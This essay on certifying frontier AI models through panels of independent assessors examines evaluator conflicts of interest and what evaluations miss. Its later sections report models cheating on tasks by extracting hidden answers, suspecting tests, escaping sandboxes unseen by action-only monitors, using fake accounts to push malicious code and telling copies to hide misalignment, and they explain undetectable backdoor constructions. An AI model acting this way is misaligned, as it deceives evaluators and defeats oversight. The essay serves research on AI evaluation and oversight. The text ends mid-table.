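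If several notaries had tested a checkpoint in this environment, all of them would have misunderstood what they were measuring. A model could have failed because it visited real websites, or succeeded by using information from the internet that it was not supposed to have. The notaries' scores might have matched, but their statement that the model had worked in a sealed network would have been false. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Each notary could make these checks itself instead of relying on the supplier's description.

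The fault also made it harder to judge the models' behaviour. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they were offline. In a later assessment, however, it acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment "of this severity". It has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted systems.

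Testing a model in a different setup helps to show whether a behaviour comes from the model or from a fault in one environment. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model had internet access by design in those tests, so Irregular's misconfiguration could not have been the cause.

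## Who assesses frontier models, and what they have in common

Assessors can share funders, former colleagues and a dependence on the developer, as well as models and software. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside organisations assess their models from inside the company, and some of the terms are public. These organisations would be obvious candidates for notaries, although neither company set this up as a quorum. Their agreements and finances therefore show how independent a real panel might be.

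### METR, SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it would give a team from METR "employee-like access". Its evaluators also include SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to leave out certain sensitive information.

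METR relies on donations. It takes no cash from the companies it assesses and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but developers give it model access and free tokens for its evaluations and research. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so no developer could easily force it to close.

Accenture's position is different because Anthropic pays it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes alignment assessments, safeguard tests and attempts to make models misbehave. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic expects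 embedded evaluators to have access comparable to an employee's, but it wrote in September that no standards existed for what information they should see or how they should report their findings.

Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so the firm as a whole is unlikely to depend on one client, but the unit that does the work might.

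METR's first months in this role also show how much a developer can keep from readers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR assessed how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

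Readers therefore know that something is missing, but they cannot check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A second assessor would be especially useful here, but only Anthropic can give one access.

Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had needed fewer redactions. It assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted no additional information that was important to METR's conclusions. Competitors would probably learn more from details of a company's research speed, which may explain the difference.

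### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and two of the assessors published their own accounts.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training checkpoints, data and researchers | Two reports |
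| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a later test of monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning, and past transcripts | One report, covering released models only |
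| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by examining models' internals | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

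OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information in Transluce's report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted version, and Transluce can complain to the committee about access or redactions.

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that. In a threshold scheme, an assessor's signature on a statement from such a conversation could therefore add little to the developer's own attestation.

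Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but several researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot falls short of this. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

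The assessors' narrow scopes also limit their usefulness in a quorum. If all four signed one certificate covering everything in the table, most of its statements would have been checked by only one or two of them. Four signatures on a statement that only Apollo had examined would provide no more assurance than Apollo's alone.

Some of the assessors' subjects overlap. Apollo and METR both look for misbehaviour that arises during training, and Apollo and Transluce both examine tests for deception. Two or three informed assessors might therefore sign a carefully worded statement about one training run, though METR and Apollo would both have to examine that run.

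Such a statement would be difficult to write. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can verify or refute. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

### Government institutes

Public money pays for the government institutes, so they don't need donations or fees from the industry, but they may still depend on developers for access. OpenAI wrote in a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey that it had worked with the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the firm Pattern Labs. It gave third-party assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI reported findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes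 about its models, so readers learned of them through the company.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on Pattern Labs, later renamed Irregular, for tests. The firm supplied the misconfigured environment from which Claude models attacked real organisations.

METR also partners with the UK AI Security Institute, belongs to a NIST consortium on AI safety, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR, Apollo and the UK institute all use the Inspect test framework. Adding the UK institute to a panel would bring in a different funder and employer, but its methods might overlap with METR's.

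### Money, staff and premises

Transluce gives the clearest figures on industry funding. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, personal donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and those from OpenAI employees made up another 6%. The donations were unrestricted, and the companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce does not hold equity in AI developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

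Most of this money came from people who work for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, the company Transluce is now assessing. A donor with Anthropic shares might welcome a harsh report about OpenAI, or might prefer reports that reassure the public about the whole industry. It is therefore unclear which way the donations would bias Transluce, if at all.

Goodfire has a tie to the same competitor, Anthropic, which invested in it in April 2025, 19 months before OpenAI announced Goodfire as an assessor. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, who pointed out the investment in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

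Bak-Coleman also lists people who have moved between developers and assessors, or might do so. One evaluator who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman traced this to METR's own disclosures. A contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI. A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's system card.

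There are also personal links between assessors. In an earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, had been a founding adviser to Transluce.

The table lists these ties for the six private assessors. A dash means the table has no documented entry, but a tie may still exist.

| Tie | METR | SecureBio | Accenture | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
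|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support from developers | Free tokens, no cash | – | Anthropic pays | – | OpenAI covers computing, no cash | – |
| Donors | No frontier company employees | – | – | – | 38% of 2025 revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic employees | – |
| Investors | – | – | – | – | – | Anthropic (2025) |
| Staff movement | One evaluator in job talks with Anthropic, one contributor formerly at OpenAI | – | – | – | One co-author formerly an OpenAI consultant, one former adviser on METR's board | – |
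| Premises or equipment | Anthropic, OpenAI | – | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who controls model access | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who can restrict publication | Anthropic, OpenAI | – | – | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

METR and Transluce have some of the longest entries partly because they disclose a lot. Simply counting ties would penalise them for that disclosure and reward organisations that publish nothing.

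### The dispute over independence

SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not meaningfully independent, is too small and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

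Gyges also objects to METR's finances. The tokens METR accepts are the main product AI companies sell, and Gyges values them at millions of dollars. METR split off from an organisation supported by the charity Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR later received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but acknowledges having no proof.

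Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. This is a serious objection to having METR supervise Anthropic generally. It matters less for a notary, who only has to check a particular statement about a particular checkpoint, provided the statement is narrow enough for a small team to check.

Bak-Coleman questions whether the public can reasonably trust the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce, given its members' ties to AI companies. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman does not accuse particular evaluators of giving false verdicts. The test, borrowed from METR's own conflict policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment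 materially less.

The Forum's standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), requires evaluators to publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy, disclose potential conflicts, and confirm that the developer exercised no organisational or financial control over them. Transluce wrote its policy to comply with AEF-1, and the Forum lists METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and SecureBio's principles among early examples of adoption.

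Bak-Coleman finds several gaps in AEF-1. Its question about staff employment covers only people who "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors, which leaves out someone who left one of those companies last month or has a job offer from one. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although evaluators would have to disclose a competitor's equity stake. And it can't stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose future access if they write a critical report.

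These criticisms are reasonable. The first gap would be easy to close, but the last is harder. Transluce, for example, hopes to follow its six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details are not final. Even a standard that requires Transluce to disclose what access it received this year cannot guarantee that OpenAI will invite it back next year.

The AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter asks for more than AEF-1's disclosures. It says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess, and should accept no reward that depends on their findings. It also says companies should give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, and redact only to protect specific interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Finally, it calls for protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after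 an unflattering report. OpenAI's pilot does not meet the access condition. Accenture would meet the business condition only if it did no other significant work with Anthropic.

METR's published reviews suggest that it does not simply endorse what Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

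In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR criticised Anthropic, which controls its access, and Anthropic did not prevent publication. But both reviews agreed with Anthropic on the most important question, so they cannot show what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. METR's ties to Anthropic give readers a reason to look for other evidence, but they are not evidence that METR was wrong, and the agreement could be entirely correct.

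### Which ties could affect several verdicts

The number of assessors a tie affects can matter more than how improper the tie looks. Suppose again that five notaries each wrongly pass 10% of unsafe checkpoints, independently, and that any three can issue a certificate. The table shows the chance of certifying an unsafe checkpoint if a tie either doubles the error rate of the notaries it affects or makes them sign every checkpoint.

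| Notaries the tie reaches | Error rate doubles to 20% | Notary always signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| One | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Two | 2.0% | 27% |
| Three | 3.0% | 100% |

Even if one notary is completely captured, two others must also make a mistake for the attestation to be wrong, so the risk stays below the 10% for a single honest assessor. The middle column may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that notaries under the same pressure still make their mistakes independently.

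Many of the ties that Bak-Coleman and Gyges describe each affect only one assessor. The METR evaluator's job talks could bias METR's vote on Anthropic, but they give Apollo or SecureBio no reason to agree. The same applies to Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, its payments to Accenture, and individual contributors' past work for OpenAI. Such ties can still make one assessor's verdict worthless. A panel can limit their effect by removing the people concerned from the assessment or, if the tie involves the whole organisation, by not counting its signature towards the threshold. Similarly, two American heart associations let members of their medical guideline panels with relevant commercial ties join discussions but not vote on the recommendations affected.

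Staff movement could become a wider problem. Frontier developers and evaluators hire from the same small group of specialists, so employees of several assessors may hope for a job at the same developer. That hope can influence them even if nobody makes an offer, and a disclosure rule that covers only formal offers and current employment would miss it.

Industry money might also reach several assessors, but the documents support a weaker claim than the critics make. Transluce received donations from Anthropic employees, and METR received money indirectly from Coefficient. Both sources involve people with a financial interest in Anthropic, but they don't show that one donor could influence both organisations, let alone a quorum. To tell whether any donor's money reached three notaries, a panel would need each member to disclose its largest original donors, including those who gave through intermediaries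 such as RAND.

Dattani's roles connect METR and Transluce directly, but a former adviser has much less influence over an organisation than a current director. Even if this link corrupted both, they would still be one vote short of the three needed under a 3-of-5 rule. METR's roles at Anthropic and OpenAI create a different risk, because a mistake in its methods or an intrusion into its systems could affect assessments of both companies.

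Assessors face a real risk of intrusion. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried to get internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither group reached sensitive information, and it increased its spending on security. An intruder who gained control of METR's vote would still have only one vote on each panel.

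The assessors' strongest documented tie by far is to the developer. When the checkpoint is OpenAI's, the dependency table shows that all four assessors depend on OpenAI, which approves their access, provides a secure place to work and can redact what they publish. OpenAI could therefore mislead the whole panel, and an attacker who compromised its internal systems might be able to as well.

It could also happen by accident. METR plans to examine monitoring records from OpenAI's largest training run, and Apollo has access to monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged. If a logging fault had removed the same incident from both sets of data, both teams could work competently and still miss it. Transluce might find it in older transcripts, unless the fault had affected those too. Refusing payment would not help, nor would replacing METR with another assessor who used the same records.

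A reader of three redacted reports cannot tell whether the assessors relied on different evidence or on one document that the developer gave to all of them, although the redactions don't make any assessor's private conclusion less accurate. Each assessor could disclose where its main evidence came from, and whether it had checked that evidence outside the developer's systems, without revealing the evidence itself.

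Nobody has measured how often these organisations make the same mistakes. If evaluators publish their disagreements, as the Forum has asked, they could provide some of the first data. When two assessors examine the same claim and one passes it while the other rejects it, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the rate at which they disagree.

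## What every assessor of a finished checkpoint may miss

Five assessors with different funders, tools and graders, and full cooperation from the developer, could still be wrong together because they would be examining the same checkpoint. That checkpoint might behave better in tests than in ordinary use, or contain a hidden trigger that no test can find. Some of the danger may also have arisen while the developer was still training the model and using it internally.

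### Models that suspect a test

A model is test-aware if it can recognise that someone is assessing it. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a test-aware model capable of deception could appear harmless in evaluations and behave differently after release.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presented results from the institute's tests of unreleased models. One test concerned alignment, or whether a model acts as its developer intends. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases in that test that it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

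The 96% comes from one test, and a model can consider a possibility without believing it. The figure also doesn't show that the model behaved any differently. To interpret it, notaries would need to know how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. If it suspects a test just as often then, its suspicion doesn't distinguish tests from real use, and its behaviour in tests may be typical. If it rarely does, it could behave well in nearly every test and badly in nearly all real use. In earlier work on sabotage, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when prompted to, though a model busy with a task may notice less.

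Anthropic has a measure more closely tied to behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. Awareness of the test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

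Two experiments suggest that awareness of being evaluated can improve a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing a model's awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

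Awareness can also make behaviour worse. During the institute's cyber tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real.

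Even competent organisations with a great deal of data can disagree about what a good test result means. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Adding notaries does not correct this kind of error. Suppose a checkpoint does something dangerous in 1% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 96% of tests. Notaries would see the dangerous behaviour in only 0.04% of their runs, 1/25 of the true rate. One notary with 1,000 runs would have a 33% chance of seeing it at least once. Five notaries with 1,000 different runs each would have an 86% chance, but their combined estimate would still average 0.04%. If all five used the same scenarios and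 the model responded the same way each time, the last four would learn nothing new.

Notaries can measure part of the effect by running the same test with and without a cue that it is a test. They can also look for suspicion in the model's written reasoning, though this is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

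An assessor who sees only a model's actions may miss even more. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the model's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

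### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

An assessor who notices misbehaviour still has to decide how to count it. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could query the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through OpenAI's interface and read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its Codex agent software and updated answers to important questions from an earlier METR questionnaire.

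METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent program. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it packed code into its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended on what METR did with such runs:

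| Runs with cheating count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | – |

All three rules have drawbacks. A model that steals the answer may or may not be able to do the task, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and it also regards its tasks as unreliable for horizons as long as 270 hours.

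METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Suppose METR and two other notaries had instead voted on the statement "this checkpoint's time horizon is below 24 hours". Given the same transcripts, all three could have signed under METR's usual scoring rule and refused under either of the other rules. Readers of a yes-or-no certificate would not have learned that one choice about scoring could change the estimate more than twentyfold. Signatures on the broader statement about the Critical threshold would have matched METR's opinion, but would not have shown how much that opinion depended on OpenAI's own data.

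A signature might also have suggested more authority than METR had. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned the public not to treat the assessment as robust formal oversight.

A certificate that a model "showed no misbehaviour" would be even harder to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious ones. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide them. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR wrote that a traditional assessment before release cannot settle this question,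 which requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Other assessors face the same difficulty. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating, checks it against examples that people have identified, and still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. peralice nearly missed some of Fable 5.2's cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that the flagged runs looked like grader errors, until closer inspection showed that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described. Five notaries who read only the explanations would probably all have missed the cheating.

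### Hidden triggers that no test can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger. Unlike cheating, which leaves traces in a transcript, a backdoor may leave none until someone uses it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find.

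Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, for example in the requested amount. Their first construction uses a digital signature:

1. The company creates a private signing key and a matching public key.
2. It adds a component to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. The component checks the signature with the public key.
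3. If the signature is valid, the component replaces the model's answer with whatever the company wants. Otherwise the model answers as before.

The company can sign any application and hide the signature in the unimportant digits. Anyone else who found an input on which the original and altered models differ would have forged a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Even someone who has already seen several triggered inputs cannot make a new one. The method works for any training procedure.

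The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but without them the notaries' digital signatures would not be secure. Larger panels do not help, because the theorem covers any tester with realistic computing power, and five notaries who pool their questions are equivalent to one somewhat larger tester.

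Access to the weights helps against this first construction because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature-checking component. An assessor might notice it and refuse to certify the model, even if they could not find a trigger.

Inspection fails against their second construction, but they proved this only for much simpler networks. In random Fourier feature networks, the developer draws the first layer of weights at random and trains only the last. A malicious developer can draw the first layer from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding that pattern to an input reverses the model's answer. No efficient inspector can tell the altered network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data, as long as certain lattice problems are hard. Post-quantum cryptography relies on related problems. A similar construction for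 another simple type of network relies on the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

This second kind of backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the pattern. The proof also does not extend to frontier models, whose developers adjust the initial random weights through long training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

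The second construction also limits what a proof of training can guarantee. The malicious developer runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so the proof has to cover those too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, the developer could prove it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together. If the notaries ran those servers, one honest notary would be enough, as in distributed key generation.

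Later work is more encouraging for defenders when the attacker can only tamper with training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose secret rule enters the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it by rerunning the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this result: the attacker's success and the defender's recovery of the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was not.

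Notaries can seldom use this defence, because they rarely have examples of an undiscovered trigger. Kaneko's result also does not apply to a developer who tampers with the random numbers or changes the weights directly to insert the backdoor, the method used in research by Draguns and colleagues that Kaneko cites. The theorems show what notaries cannot rule out when they distrust the developer, but not that any released model contains such a backdoor. A careful notary could sign a statement that its methods found no trigger, but could not certify that the checkpoint has no backdoor.

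### Risks that arise before the final checkpoint

A release candidate could pass even a perfect test after an earlier checkpoint had already caused harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that developers may face some of the most severe risks long before release, while using a model internally. A misaligned model might start running copies of itself without permission or corrupt the training of its successor.

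Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. For example, they depend on whether the company's monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to warnings. Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident, which it says arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it.

In October, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control:

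- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect reasoning about it.

Tests of the finished checkpoint bear directly on the second claim and partly on the fourth. The first and third concern past events, so assessors need records or earlier checkpoints to verify them. Apollo had an interest in making this argument, since it became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors seven weeks later. But METR reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, and the argument doesn't depend on who the assessor is.

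Apollo Research acknowledges that, even with access during development, outsiders cannot feasibly learn as much about a training run as the people who carried it out. It still supports involving them because they can specialise in detecting such behaviour and can study several developers.

### What a certificate should contain

Notaries cannot remove all of these blind spots, but they can avoid signing statements that conceal them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. A certificate should likewise address specific claims and describe how each notary reached its answer.

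METR already publishes much of this information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) begin their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by saying that they saw only Anthropic's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but that it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

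Access to reasoning should have its own entry, because an assessor who cannot read a model's reasoning is less likely to notice that the model suspects it is being tested. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers disclose whether third parties have this access, and notes that at least one leading developer has already done so. The table shows what a certificate could have included for GPT-5.6 Sol.

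| Entry | Details from METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Final and "railfree" versions, reached through OpenAI's interface |
| Tests and scoring | Time Horizon 1.1 tasks; 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating counts |
| Access | Raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to key questions |
| Evidence from the developer | Other benchmark scores and reports of internal incidents |
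| Test awareness | Substantial reasoning about the test environment; no estimate of its effect |
| Conditions | Confidentiality agreement; OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Expiry | None |

The missing expiry date matters because new tools can make an unchanged checkpoint more dangerous. UK AISI lists events that call for new tests, including a major update, a new tool such as web search, fine-tuning, and an increase in the amount of text the model can process. Other people's advances can matter too, such as an agent program that gets more out of the same model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on monitoring during use and repeated authorisation.

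A certificate therefore needs both a fixed expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner. Readers' software can check the date and detect a new hash or a listed change in configuration, if the developer reports the configuration honestly. It cannot detect that someone has published a better agent program or found a fault in the original tests, so the notaries have to watch for such events and post a withdrawal in the transparency log.

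The fixed expiry date protects readers who never look at the log. Suppose certificates last 90 days and the notaries need a week to withdraw one after a serious discovery. Someone who checks the log daily would rely on the outdated certificate for at most about eight days, but someone who never checks could rely on it for almost 90. Certificates that expire sooner would reduce that risk, but the notaries would have to repeat their work more often. They could reduce this work by rerunning only the tests that a change might affect, provided the renewed certificate gives the date of each test.

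## How to build a quorum whose members fail separately

Three of the five notaries in the running example rely on one test vendor, so a corrupt vendor can produce a false certificate without bribing any of them. The panel can remove this weakness by counting each group of connected notaries as one signature.

### Counting groups instead of signatures

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the dependencies behind the kind of statement the panel will sign. A shared test vendor matters for a safety claim but not for a hash.
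2. Remove the dependencies that are cheap to remove.
3. Put notaries that still share a serious dependency into one group, and give each group one vote.
4. Decide how many groups must agree, then recount how many separate compromises a false certificate would take.

Skipping the second step can leave all the notaries in one group. A, C and D share the test vendor, A and B a cloud provider, B and E a signing library, and D and E a funder. If every link counted, all five notaries would form one group with one vote. If B then changed its cloud provider and its signing library, and E replaced the funder it shares with D, the groups would be {A, C, D}, {B} and {E}.

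The table compares four rules for this improved panel. It assumes that A, C and D always err together because of the vendor's program, and that each group errs independently on 10% of checkpoints. One compromise means taking over one notary or one supplier.

| Rule | Compromises to forge | Compromises to block | Unsafe checkpoints certified | Safe checkpoints refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5 notaries | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
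| Any 4 of 5 notaries | 2 | 1 | 1.9% | 11% |
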